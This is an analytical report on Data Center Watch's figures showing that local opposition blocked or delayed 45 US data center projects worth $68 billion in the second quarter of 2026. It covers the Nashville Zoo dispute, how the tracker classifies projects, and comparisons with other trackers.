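# Local opposition to US data centers in the second quarter of 2026: the Data Center Watch figures

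## What did Data Center Watch report in September 2026?

Between April and June 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 45 data center projects in the United States, with a combined planned value of about $68 billion. The count comes from Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks resistance to data centers. Bloomberg published the figures on September 21, 2026, under the headline "New Data Centers Worth $68 Billion Disrupted in US, Data Show". The Los Angeles Times ran the story a day later as "AI backlash puts $68 billion in U.S. data center projects on hold". Data Center Watch (2026) then announced the report in its newsletter, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, and linked to both articles.

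In this count, "blocked" roughly means that a project will not go ahead, and "delayed" means that it is behind schedule but still planned. The $68 billion is the total investment that developers had publicly planned for both groups, not money spent or lost. The average is about $1.5 billion per project. According to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), the 45 projects made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in the quarter. The totals for January to March were higher, at 75 projects and about $130 billion.

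The report also put numbers on the opposition itself. Data Center Watch counted 843 groups working against data centers, in every state except Hawaii. A group can be anything from an informal residents' page to a chartered organization, so the figure gives little idea of how many people are involved. It has grown very fast, though. Fortune (2026) gave Data Center Watch's count as 396 at the end of 2025 and 833 in the first quarter of 2026. (In late January, S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) still had the number at 188, which probably came from an earlier report.)

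About 30 statehouses introduced or adopted measures on where data centers may go, how they get electricity or how much water they use. A bill that one legislator filed and nobody voted on counts the same as a law in force, so the number is better evidence of political attention than of new restrictions.

Data Center Watch also reported that a Change.org petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures during the quarter.

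### The Tennessee petition

The petition is almost certainly the Nashville Zoo's. TechSpot's account does not name the Tennessee project, but the state, website, dates and size all match. The zoo was fighting a plan by DC BLOX, an Atlanta digital infrastructure company, to build a data center beside its grounds. News Channel 5, a Nashville television station, reported that the zoo created the petition on June 3 and had 19,852 verified signatures about a day later. The total passed half a million over Father's Day weekend, according to Commercial Observer's *Nashville Zoo Proving a Beast of an Opponent for Data Center*. *America's AI hunger has reached the Nashville Zoo* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported more than 533,700 signatures by June 29, the day before the quarter ended.

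According to TechSpot, the petition drew more than a third of all signatures on the platform during the quarter, but the comparison presumably covers only petitions about data centers. If 533,700 signatures were more than a third of the platform's total, that total would be below about 1.6 million, far too few for three months of petitions on every subject. Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead analyst, cited the continued growth in signatures as one sign that opposition is spreading. If the comparison does cover only data center petitions, the petition's share is a reason for caution about that sign, because one campaign, less than a month old, supplied over a third of the quarter's signatures.

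The Nashville Zoo keeps more than 3,700 animals of 350 species and breeds endangered clouded leopards. In its petition, the zoo wrote about the electricity and water that data centers consume, and asked how anyone could know that the building would not do irreversible damage to its animals. The country singer Brad Paisley supported the campaign in a series of videos, which Quiroz-Gutierrez credits with a surge in signatures. Paisley also objected that AI takes musicians' work without permission. Many signers may therefore live far from Nashville, and some may have been objecting to AI in general.

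The first phase would cover about 69,000 square feet, a little more than a football field, and a possible second building would add 261,000. DC BLOX told Fortune that it had designed the site as "a digital connectivity hub and not as a large AI factory". Axios' *Opposition to data center near Nashville Zoo grows as city plays catch-up* (2026) reported an earlier statement in which the company pointed out that a small data center already stood on the site and that the new one would bring in tax revenue. Opponents were more worried about the expansion. In July the company offered to drop it and give the zoo part of the land, but the zoo turned the offer down, according to Praino's *Nashville Zoo Rejects DC Blox Data Center MOU* (2026).

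The largest petition of the quarter opposed a project that looks quite unlike the giant AI campuses behind most of the $68 billion. The number of signatures on a petition has little to do with the size of the project it opposes.

### Who made the figures

Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, which TechSpot describes as an AI intelligence company and S&P Global as an AI security firm. On its website, which does not name its clients, Data Center Watch calls itself both a boutique research firm and a consulting firm. Its staff monitor activist groups, state and local elected officials, and organizing on social media to help clients "identify and evaluate political risks to large data center projects". This service would suit developers and the investors, lenders and suppliers who depend on them. In 2026 the project extended its reporting to Europe, Australia, South Africa and other regions.

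The firm publishes its headline totals for free and sells the rest. The page for the previous report, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), has the number of projects, their approximate value and a few paragraphs of findings, all free to read. Readers can buy a ten-slide summary for general audiences directly, but they have to ask for the price of the full report, which contains data on each project, case studies and political analysis. For the second quarter, Data Center Watch again offered the report for purchase and described its main themes in the free newsletter.

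Someone who has not bought the full report cannot check, for each project in the $68 billion total, whether the town really refused it, whether the developer had other reasons to withdraw, where the dollar figure came from, or whether the project was already counted in the first-quarter total. For example, it is unclear from the public summaries whether the Nashville project is one of the 45. At the end of June DC BLOX had its permits and intended to build, so there was little reason, at best, to call the project delayed and none to call it blocked.

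Press coverage does not fill the gap, because the articles share one source. TechSpot quotes Vila from Bloomberg's story. 凤凰网's *AI数据中心反对声浪高涨，美国680亿美元项目遭搁置* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the same story, attributes the figures to a report that Data Center Watch supplied to Bloomberg.

A firm that sells advice on political risk gains from large, alarming totals, though that is no evidence that the totals are wrong. The firm also has some incentive to be accurate, because a client who paid for project-level data and found invented cases in it would presumably not come back. Local newspapers and council minutes record many of these disputes, so an outsider with enough time could build a separate list and compare the two.

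The count of 45 projects is probably more reliable than the $68 billion total. Wrongly including one project would change the count by about 2%, but if that project were a $7 billion campus, it would change the total by about 10%. The words "at least" allow for projects that Data Center Watch missed, but not for projects that it should have left out.

### What a data center is, and how people state its size

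The servers in a data center run day and night and turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the building needs cooling equipment such as fans and chillers, and often water. It also needs a heavy-duty power connection, fiber-optic cables and usually backup generators in case the grid fails. Ordinary data centers have operated this way for decades without attracting much notice, and many are no bigger than a warehouse.

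AI has made data centers larger. AI developers train a large model by running one calculation across many thousands of specialized chips that constantly exchange results, which is much easier when the chips are close together. Answering users' questions with the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes more computing. The companies that build most for both purposes are the hyperscalers, firms that run computing at very large scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. To power their sites, data center developers ask for larger grid connections or plan their own generation, and according to TechSpot, those plans can provoke more opposition, especially where they involve natural gas.

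The most informative measure of a data center's size is the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or, for the very largest, gigawatts (GW); 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Residents of Trenton, Ohio spent months fighting a 250 MW data center on former farmland in the city's industrial park, according to WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026). They then submitted a petition to ban any data center above 25 MW. Averaged over a year, an American home draws a little over one kilowatt, so a 250 MW data center running at full power would draw about as much as 200,000 homes. S&P Global's analysts expected US data centers to draw 82.3 GW from utilities in 2026, more than 300 times as much as the Trenton data center.

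Dollars are the other common measure, and the one that makes headlines. Google's proposed data center in Hermantown, Minnesota, is a $2 billion project. Dollar figures are harder to compare than megawatts because developers count different things. An announced cost may cover only the buildings, or it may include the chips, which can cost more than everything else combined. It may also cover just a first phase or a whole campus that would take a decade to finish. Data Center Watch's total combines these figures despite the differences.

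Square footage, the unit used in the Nashville coverage, is the least useful measure because one data center can need several times as much power as another with the same floor area.

### Who has to approve one

No single authority in the United States says yes or no to a data center. A typical large project needs agreement from several bodies, each of which looks at a different part of the plan:

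- The town, city or county controls the use of the land. Staff review the plans, a planning commission usually makes a recommendation, and elected members vote if the project needs a change in the rules. In Matthews, North Carolina, developers pulled a project off the council's agenda after the mayor told them it faced unanimous defeat, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- The state issues many of the environmental permits, for instance for the exhaust from generators, and can offer or withhold tax breaks. It may also require an environmental review, which local governments often carry out. In Hermantown, the proposed campus went on hold amid challenges over whether the city's review was adequate.
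- The electric utility has to agree to supply the site. It works out which power lines and substations the site needs, and whether there is enough generation to serve it.
- The utility's regulator, usually a state commission, approves what the utility may charge and much of what it may build. In November 2025, Virginia's commission approved a separate rate class for very large users in the territory of Dominion Energy, the state's biggest utility. Special rates and contract terms of this kind are called large-load tariffs, and they are meant to keep the cost of serving data centers off other customers' bills.

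Approval from one body does not bind the others. A project can have its land and council approval and still wait years for power, or have a utility contract and lose the council vote. Opponents therefore have several places to intervene. It is also harder to tell what stopped a project, because the developer may be waiting for power and facing local opposition at the same time.

Most of the public fights are over land and happen at the first of these bodies. Three terms come up constantly. Rezoning is when a local government changes what an owner may build on a piece of land, for example from farming to industry. By-right development is building that the zoning already allows, so officials check the plans against the rules and no elected body votes on whether to approve the project. A moratorium is a temporary legal pause on permits or construction, which a government usually adopts while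 it writes new rules.

A developer who needs a rezoning must win over politicians, whom residents can pressure. Residents have much less leverage over by-right projects, and the zoo in Nashville faced this problem with DC BLOX. The company had picked land that the city had already designated for industry. Nashville had no zoning rules specifically for data centers at the time, and a city official had determined that the existing rules allowed one there. "This building is vested," a company lawyer told the planning commission in June, meaning that the company had a legal right to build under the old rules whatever the city did next. Williams reports in *Data Center Company Pays $23 Million for Zoo-Area Site* that the company paid $23 million for the 23.49-acre site in July.

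In response, the city's planning commission backed one bill to create zoning rules for data centers and another to impose a moratorium until the rules were ready. The resulting six-month pause on permit applications ended on December 1, according to the local site Focal News. By then the new rules existed, and the remaining dispute was over whether they applied to a project that already had its permits.

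The zoo and city council member Courtney Johnston had challenged the official's original decision (Elliott, 2026, *Zoo-Area Data Center Faces Setback*). On December 3, the city's Board of Zoning Appeals, which hears disputes over how officials apply the zoning code, ruled that DC BLOX could not go ahead under the old rules (Montesinos, 2026, *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*). The company can still appeal to a court (Elliott, *Data center planned for Nashville Zoo area faces setback*) or try to build under the new rules.

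## How does Data Center Watch decide that a project was blocked or delayed?

Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* (2025), contains the only full public description of its method. The report covers roughly the two years to March 2025 and lists all 16 projects behind the headline total, with a short account of each dispute and a value where one was public. The free pages for later periods have no such list, so the 2025 report is the best place to see how the analysts apply their rules.

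The analysts examined the 28 states where Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft had data centers of 50 MW or more in planning or development. They read local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements from those states, and built a database of activism and of the officials involved in blocking or delaying projects. They then sorted the stalled projects into two classes and added up the investment developers had publicly disclosed.

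Data Center Watch used the 50 MW threshold to choose which states to search. It doesn't seem to have been a minimum size for listed projects, since only two of the 16 entries give a capacity in megawatts. The developer also didn't have to be one of the four big companies. Amazon is behind three of the projects, and most of the rest belong to specialist developers and property investors.

The PDF version links to the evidence for each project. For a dispute in Peculiar, Missouri, Data Center Watch linked to the opponents' Facebook group and to articles in The New York Times and The Washington Post. For one in Fauquier County, Virginia, it linked to a local news site and to the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that campaigns on data centers. An opposition group's own page is good evidence that the group exists, but much weaker evidence that it made a developer leave. Readers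 can follow the links and reach their own conclusions, which they can't do with the free 2026 pages.

A search that starts from activists will mostly find projects that activists oppose. If a developer quietly dropped a project because the utility couldn't supply power, it would probably never enter the database. Such omissions are fine for a list of contested projects, but they matter a lot for any claim about what share of all projects run into trouble.

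### The definitions

Under Data Center Watch's 2025 definitions, a project is blocked if its development has definitively stopped, either because local authorities denied a permit or because the developer withdrew in response to local opposition. A project is delayed if its original timeline has slipped but the developer is still working toward approval. The delay can come from an extended regulatory review, a temporary permit denial, a legal challenge, or local opposition strong enough to make the developer modify or postpone its plans.

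Taken literally, only the last of these requires opposition from residents. A project would meet the definition if county staff spent an extra six months on a traffic study. The analysts presumably didn't intend this, because they described the report as covering disruption "primarily driven by organized activist groups". But the published method has no test for whether activists were the main driver of a project's disruption. It also sets no minimum length for a delay and doesn't define when a delay ends.

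"Opposition" is also defined broadly. It includes efforts to obstruct a data center or the infrastructure that supplies its energy, such as transmission lines, as well as campaigns for restrictive zoning, new regulations or special taxes. Groups that fight new power plants count if their work could indirectly hinder data centers in the area. A project can therefore stay on the list because of a dispute over a substation, even after the dispute over the building has ended.

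If a developer revives a blocked project, Data Center Watch's analysts reclassify it as delayed, reasoning that activists disrupted the original timeline. If the developer instead withdraws and proposes something similar at a different site nearby, the analysts count the new proposal as a separate project, and the old one stays blocked.

Data Center Watch also warned in the report that blaming delays exclusively on political risk and local opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape" in which power supply, infrastructure, incentives and the wider market also play a part. The title uses the careful phrase "amid local opposition", but the one-sentence summary below it, which most readers will remember instead, says that a wave of opposition blocked and delayed the projects.

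### The 16 projects in the first report

| Place | Developer | Disclosed value | Class | Situation by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona | Tract | $14 billion | Blocked | Developer withdrew, then announced a similar project nearby |
| Peculiar, Missouri | Diode Ventures | $1.5 billion | Blocked | City removed data centers from its zoning code |
| Chesterton, Indiana | Provident | $1.3 billion | Blocked | Developer withdrew |
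| Richmond, Virginia | DC BLOX | $500 million | Blocked | Developer withdrew, then announced a smaller plan for the same site |
| Catlett Station, Virginia | Headwaters | $400 million | Blocked | Developer withdrew before a hearing |
| Cascade Locks, Oregon | Roundhouse | $100 million | Blocked | Port authority dropped the project after voters recalled two officials |
| Prince William, Virginia | QTS and Compass | $24.7 billion | Delayed | County had rezoned the land; opponents were in court |
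| Culpeper County, Virginia | Culpeper Acquisitions | $12 billion | Delayed | Planning commission voted no; developer asked to defer the final vote |
| King George, Virginia | Amazon | $6 billion | Delayed | New county board reopened an agreed deal |
| Midlothian, Virginia | Province Group | $3 billion | Delayed | County approved it 3–2 |
| Fort Worth, Texas | WUSF 5 Rock Creek East | $750 million | Delayed | Council approved the zoning; site plan still to come |
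| Alexandria, Virginia | Starwood | $165 million | Delayed | County gave initial approval; state decision on power lines pending |
| Santa Clara, California | GI Partners | $79 million | Delayed | Council approved it after a five-month delay |
| Warrenton, Virginia | Amazon | Undisclosed | Delayed | Court ordered a pause of at least a year |
| Burns Harbor, Indiana | Provident | Undisclosed | Delayed | Developer withdrew its petition to revise it |
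| Manassas, Virginia | Amazon | Undisclosed | Delayed | County postponed the hearing twice |

The six blocked projects add up to $17.8 billion and the delayed ones to about $46.7 billion. Data Center Watch reported $18 billion and $46 billion, for a total of $64 billion. These figures match the sums apart from some loose rounding.

Prince William, Tract's Arizona project and Culpeper together account for $50.7 billion, nearly four fifths of the total. The Prince William project, which opponents were fighting in at least three lawsuits, makes up 38% of the total. The 13 projects with a disclosed value average about $5 billion, but their median is only $1.3 billion. Nine of the 16 projects, and almost three quarters of the value, are in Virginia.

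The three projects without a disclosed value are included in the project count but add nothing to the dollar total, so in this respect the total is too low. One of them is Amazon's planned 220,000-square-foot project in Warrenton. DC BLOX planned up to 195,000 square feet near Richmond for $500 million, and at the same price per square foot, the Warrenton project alone would add roughly $560 million.

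The same gap may affect the newer figures. *Data center opposition has consolidated*, Data Center Watch's page for the second half of 2025, describes the annual total as the sum of "publicly disclosed values", so the rule was still in use then. (The page gives that total as both $156 billion and $152 billion, without explaining the difference.) If about the same share of the 45 projects from the second quarter of 2026 lacked a value, roughly eight would add nothing to the $68 billion. The average for the others would then be about $1.8 billion, compared with $1.5 billion across all 45.

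### Cases that strain the definitions

None of the six blocked projects was simply denied a permit, although the definition lists permit denial first. The developer withdrew in four cases, the city rewrote its zoning in Peculiar, and a port authority changed its mind after a recall election in Cascade Locks. Most of the outright refusals are among the delayed projects. Santa Clara's planning commission denied a permit, Fort Worth's zoning commission voted against the campus, and Culpeper's planning commission unanimously rejected the rezoning. These projects count as delayed because a higher body could still overrule the refusal, as happened in Santa Clara and Fort Worth.

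The four withdrawals make up $16.2 billion of the $17.8 billion. For each one, an analyst has to decide why the developer withdrew. The reason looks fairly clear in the Arizona case, where Tract withdrew after nearby residents pressed the authorities to refuse a rezoning the project needed. The reason is harder to determine for Catlett Station. Headwaters faced organized opposition and withdrew its application before a planning commission hearing, but Data Center Watch gave no reason from the developer.

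Tract's project, which accounts for $14 billion of the $17.8 billion in blocked value, is also the largest one affected by the rule on relocation. In August 2024, three months after withdrawing, the company announced a similar project near the Buckeye airport, this time after talking to the authorities and winning the mayor's support. Under the rules this is a new project, and the old one remains blocked. That is a fair description for the residents who fought over the first site, since nobody is building there, but it is misleading for anyone who wants to know how much investment local opposition has stopped, because the investment may have moved across town.

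DC BLOX, the company in the Nashville Zoo dispute, withdrew its plan near Richmond in November 2024. In February 2025 it proposed a 65,000-square-foot building, about a third of the original size, on the same site. The rule on relocation doesn't apply because the site hasn't changed. The rule on revival would make the project delayed if a much smaller building counts as a revival. Data Center Watch kept the project on its blocked list at the full $500 million. That is defensible if the original plan was abandoned, but the published rules don't define how much a plan can shrink before it becomes a different project.

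In Indiana one developer has two entries. Provident withdrew from Chesterton in June 2024, and over the same summer its proposal in Burns Harbor, the neighboring town, ran into opposition as well. The first is blocked and the second delayed. If Provident was looking for a home for one data center, the list has turned a single investment into two disrupted projects. The dollar total escaped the duplication only because nobody had disclosed a value for Burns Harbor. (The different labels make sense under the definitions: Provident also withdrew its petition in Burns Harbor, but it planned to return with a revised version.)

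Some of the projects listed as delayed had already won approval from elected officials. Powhatan County deferred the Midlothian project in July 2024 and approved it at the end of October, but Data Center Watch still listed it as delayed five months later, at $3 billion. Data Center Watch gave as reasons that Dominion Energy would need to build a substation and power lines, which might cause further delay, and that activists were looking for other ways to stop the project. These are reasons to expect a future delay, which is useful to a client assessing risk, but they don't show that opposition was still keeping the project behind schedule. The projects in Fort Worth, Alexandria and Santa Clara had also been approved by elected officials, though the first two still needed other decisions. Together, the four projects make up a quarter of the delayed list by number but about 6% by value.

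The oddest dollar figure is the $79 million for Santa Clara, which is what GI Partners paid for the property. A four-story data center would cost far more than that to build and equip. In Warrenton, Data Center Watch knew that Amazon had paid $39 million for its plot but still listed the investment as undisclosed. The Warrenton approach seems better, since a land price is a poor guide to the planned investment, but either would do if the analysts used it consistently. Both sums are too small to affect the $64 billion total.

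The classification of Culpeper matters much more. A project counts as delayed only if its developer is still seeking approval, and Data Center Watch described this $12 billion project as inactive. It wasn't clearly blocked either, because the county board had made no final decision and the developer had not withdrawn. If the analysts had called it blocked, the blocked total would have risen to $29.8 billion. If they had treated Tract's new Arizona proposal as a revival of the old one, the blocked total would have fallen to $3.8 billion. Neither choice would have changed the combined total of $64 billion, so that figure is much more reliable than the split between blocked and delayed, which depends heavily on these two judgment calls.

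Headlines that shorten "blocked or delayed" to "blocked" can therefore mislead. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026), published by the technology site Tom's Hardware, uses "blocked" for the whole second-quarter total. In the first report, blocked projects were only 28% of the value. The free material on the second quarter of 2026 gives no split between blocked and delayed projects, and the 2025 proportion is a poor guide because it came mostly from a single project.

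### Are the rules still the same?

No free 2026 document confirms that Data Center Watch still uses its 2025 definitions. The first-quarter page and the September newsletter still use the words "blocked" and "delayed" but don't define them, and the website menu still links to the 2025 report. The paid reports may well define the terms. I infer that the definitions probably haven't changed, since a firm that sells a quarterly series has good reason to keep its categories stable.

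Data Center Watch now searches more states than it did for its first report, which covered 28 states and found 142 opposition groups in 24 of them. The 2026 reports include groups in 49 states. Some of the growth since 2025 must come from the wider search, although nobody outside the firm can say how much.

### More than half of what?

The 45 projects reportedly made up more than half of a larger set, which press accounts of the Bloomberg story describe differently. TechSpot describes it as the large developments that the group "began tracking" during the quarter. *数据中心遭遇反对潮* (2026), on the Chinese finance portal 东方财富网, has nearly the same wording but specifies new projects. *美国数据中心建设遭遇民间抵制，二季度680亿美元项目受阻* (2026), on the Chinese finance portal 金融界, refers to all the new large projects that the group tracked in the period, which a reader could easily take to mean projects that developers first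 proposed that quarter.

In every version the set is small. If 45 is more than half, the whole set has fewer than 90 projects.

If the set really is the projects proposed between April and June, the share makes sense only if the 45 stalled projects were also proposed in those months. Many probably weren't, because disputes over data centers often run for years. According to the first report, the Alexandria project was deferred in 2022 and was still waiting for a decision on its power lines in March 2025. Amazon's Warrenton project drew hundreds of people to a council meeting in 2023, well before a court paused it.

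Suppose developers proposed 80 large projects in the quarter and 45 projects stalled, 30 of them proposed in earlier years. Dividing 45 by 80 gives 56%, which is "more than half", but only 15 of the 80 new projects, or 19%, would have stalled. The 56% is higher because it includes stalled projects from earlier years but divides by only one quarter's proposals.

If the set is the projects that Data Center Watch began tracking, the share may be a true one, because all 45 would be in the set. But the share would then depend on what makes the analysts start tracking a project. Their method begins with signs of opposition, so a project that nobody fights may never enter the set, or may enter only later, when a group forms. "More than half" would then mean something like "more than half of the large projects that came to the attention of a firm looking for opposition", not that a typical new data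 center has a less than even chance of getting through.

The equivalent figure for the second quarter of 2025 had a clearer base. Data Center Watch's *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition* reports that 53 active groups targeted 30 projects, and that 20 projects were blocked or delayed that quarter. The firm gave the share as 66% of "tracked protested projects", which matches 20 out of 30. That share is high, but the analysts were probably more likely to notice a protest if it was succeeding.

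The Decoder's *Local resistance blocks $98 billion in AI data center projects*, summarizing a Los Angeles Times article, omitted the word "protested" and gave the figure as two thirds of all the projects that Data Center Watch was tracking. That makes a success rate for protests look like a failure rate for data centers. The change from 66% in 2025 to "more than half" in 2026 isn't evidence that opponents are losing more often, because the two figures may be shares of quite different sets of projects.

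### Does a project that stalls in two quarters count twice?

A quarterly count could include every project that is stuck at some point in the quarter, or only those that hit a new obstacle during it. Under the first method, a long court fight like the one in Prince William would add the same $24.7 billion to each quarterly total until it ended, so summing the quarters would greatly overstate the value of the affected projects. Data Center Watch wrote on its first-quarter page that 75 projects "were blocked or delayed in a single quarter", which fits the second method better but doesn't rule out the first.

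Counting only new obstacles reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it, because one project can face two obstacles. DC BLOX's project near Richmond was deferred in July 2024 and withdrawn in November. A quarterly series could have counted its $500 million twice, as delayed in the third quarter and as blocked in the fourth. Similarly, the city of Peculiar sent a data center plan back for reconsideration in August and moved to prohibit data centers in October. The first report avoided this problem by covering the whole period at once and giving each project a single entry.

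The "began tracking" wording bears on whether the 2026 quarterly counts overlap. If the analysts started tracking all 45 projects between April and June, none of them can have been in the first-quarter count. But the 45 would then leave out a project that was already in the database and stalled for the first time in May. If the 45 do include older projects, some could also have been in the first-quarter count, and "more than half" is no longer a true share. At least one of the two figures needs more explanation than the free material provides.

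BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled*, a short summary of an October 2026 commentary in The Guardian, attributes a count of at least 120 projects for the first half of the year to Data Center Watch. That is the sum of the two quarterly counts, 75 and 45, and the quarterly dollar totals add up to $198 billion. If Data Center Watch supplied the 120 after removing duplicates, no project was counted in both quarters. If someone else added the quarterly counts, the number of separate projects could be anywhere from 75 to 120.

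## Did opposition weaken between the first and second quarters of 2026?

Opposition probably did not weaken. Data Center Watch counted 40% fewer stalled projects in the second quarter than in the first, and their total value was about 48% lower. But that count depends on how many projects developers proposed, which decisions came due and how widely the analysts searched, as well as on how hard residents fought. Most other evidence points to growing opposition during 2026, and a rival tracker's figures imply that cancellations rose in the second quarter.

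### The series so far

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Average per project | Opposition groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | $4.0 billion | 142 |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion | 843 |

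The second row comes from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE*. The value for all of 2025 is the higher of the two totals in the *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*. That update gives the number of projects only as "dozens". The count of 48 comes from Fortune (2026), which attributes it to Vila.

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. The second quarter of 2025 is part of the annual total, and the first quarter of 2025 falls in both the first row and the third. It's also unclear when the first period began. Data Center Watch dates it from 2023 in its website menu, but gives a research timeline of May 2024 to March 2025 in the report.

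Data Center Watch had not published a figure for the third quarter of 2026 by early December. Its last two reports each came out a little under three months after the end of the quarter they covered, so the next one is probably due later in December.

The total value of projects fell in the second quarter of 2026 mostly because there were fewer of them. If the second quarter's 45 projects had been worth as much on average as the first quarter's 75, they would have totaled $78 billion. The drop in number accounts for $52 billion of the $62 billion fall, and a slightly lower average value accounts for the rest.

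Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the number of stalled projects more than doubled, but their total value fell by about 31% because the average project shrank from $4.9 billion to $1.5 billion. These figures can therefore be cited to show either that opposition is growing or that it is weakening. The count is the better guide, since a few very large campuses could explain the high value in 2025. But the smaller average may also mean that opponents now stop more projects of ordinary size, or that the analysts now list smaller ones.

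The quarterly figures also vary so widely that a 48% fall in value isn't unusual. Subtracting the second quarter of 2025 from that year's total leaves 28 projects and $58 billion for the other three quarters, or about nine projects and $19 billion per quarter. (If the analysts removed projects that had stalled twice from the annual total, the figures for those quarters were somewhat higher.) Within 15 months, the quarterly value therefore went from $98 billion to roughly $20 billion, then up to $130 billion and down to $68 billion.

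The same numbers can be described in different ways. Data Center Watch wrote that the first quarter of 2026 roughly matched the scale of all of 2025. The count was 56% higher than in 2025, and the value was 17% lower. The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* reports that the number of projects matched the 2025 total, while the headline of Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026) says that the setbacks exceeded it.

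### What other trackers found

Heatmap Pro, a market intelligence service run by the energy and climate news site Heatmap News, surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media. It counts data centers that developers canceled after local opposition, a category close to what Data Center Watch calls "blocked", and excludes delayed projects.

Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) reported at least 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, worth more than $41.7 billion and representing at least 3.5 GW of electricity demand. That broke a record set just one quarter earlier. These figures are reasonably consistent with Data Center Watch's first-quarter totals, equaling 27% of its 75 projects and 32% of its $130 billion. If the two lists mostly overlap, canceled projects made up roughly a quarter to a third of Data Center Watch's total for the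 quarter.

For the second quarter, Heatmap News' figures don't match Data Center Watch's. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) put cancellations from January to September at $260 billion or more, with about half in the third quarter. This leaves about $130 billion for the first half. Subtracting the $41.7 billion reported earlier for the first quarter gives about $88 billion for the second, more than twice the first-quarter total. It's also more than Data Center Watch's $68 billion, even though that figure includes delayed projects as well.

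The subtraction may be misleading. Heatmap News described its October figures as previously unpublished, larger than other estimates and based on a new survey of public records and financial information, which may well have raised the first-quarter figure too. But that figure would have to be above $65 billion, rather than $41.7 billion, for cancellations to have fallen at all in the second quarter. To match the 48% fall in Data Center Watch's series, it would have to be about $85 billion, more than double the original figure.

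Both series could also be right, because a project often stalls long before its developer gives up. A project that Data Center Watch counted as delayed in the winter might enter Heatmap's total only in the summer. A fall in newly stalled projects would then show up in cancellations later, if at all.

There is a third tracker, run by Relae, a climate solutions company formerly known as Carbon Direct. According to Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, Relae counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives their value as $64 billion. (Johnson also gives a total of $271 million since 2024, which can't be right if one quarter came to $64 billion. Presumably it should be $271 billion.)

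Relae's $64 billion is about half of Heatmap's total for the same three months, though both organizations count cancellations that followed local opposition. That gap is similar in size to the fall between Data Center Watch's two quarters, so comparing a first-quarter figure from one tracker with a third-quarter figure from another would be close to meaningless. Comparisons within a single tracker are safer, and both Relae's and Heatmap's data show a large increase over 2025. Heatmap recorded cancellations worth more in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025.

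### Why did the count fall?

The drop from 75 to 45 is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If projects stalled independently and at a constant rate, 120 cases over two quarters would split this unevenly less than 1% of the time. But one new state rule or court ruling can stall several projects at once, which makes large swings more common. The first quarter was also the highest on record, and the figure after a record is usually lower even if nothing has changed.

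A few very large projects can't explain the fall in the count, but they make the dollar totals hard to interpret. The largest cancellation in Heatmap's first-quarter data was Project Jarvis, a 1 GW data center near Port St. Lucie, Florida, with a planned investment of up to $13.5 billion. The project lost a planning board vote in October 2025, and its developers withdrew in February 2026, after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed AI regulation. It made up almost a third of Heatmap's dollar total for the quarter. If Data Center Watch included it at the same value, it was about a tenth of the $130 billion.

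Similarly, QTS abandoned the 2,100-acre project near Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia in early July, just after the second quarter ended, following protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global. This is the Prince William project that Data Center Watch had valued at $24.7 billion, including Compass's share. If Project Jarvis had collapsed in December and QTS had decided a week or two earlier, the value would have fallen from $116.5 billion to $92.7 billion, or by 20% instead of 48%, even with the same strength of opposition. This assumes that the second-quarter total didn't already include the Prince William project as delayed.

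The legislative calendar may have played a part. Most state legislatures meet in the first months of the year, and Data Center Watch counted more than 300 state data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026. Developers can decide to wait or leave when a bill threatens their tax breaks or permits, as in Florida. In the second quarter of 2025, Data Center Watch linked the suspension of major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota partly to lawmakers' doubts about tax breaks. By the summer of 2026, most sessions were over.

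I doubt this explains much, however. City councils and county boards make most of the decisions that stop a project, and they meet all year. In Relae's third-quarter data, local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects, seven by formal denial and four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap's cancellation count also peaked in the third quarter, when few legislatures were in session. A longer series would allow a proper test, but Data Center Watch has published separate quarterly figures for only one earlier quarter, the second of 2025.

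Developers may have proposed fewer projects. If proposals had also fallen by 40%, a 40% fall in stalled projects would mean that opposition was just as effective as before. Testing this would require the number of applications filed each quarter, but so many local governments handle approvals that there is no obvious national list. The available evidence is indirect. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Capex Grows in U.S., But Some Cracks Start to Appear* reported that actual and planned spending on US data centers continued to surge, and its *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reported the same for construction starts. But a project that breaks ground in June probably won its approvals months or years earlier, so construction could rise while proposals fell. S&P Global reported a slowdown in newly announced gas and other fossil-fuel power projects in the second quarter.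 Some of those plants would have served data centers, so this is weak evidence that developers were announcing fewer data centers.

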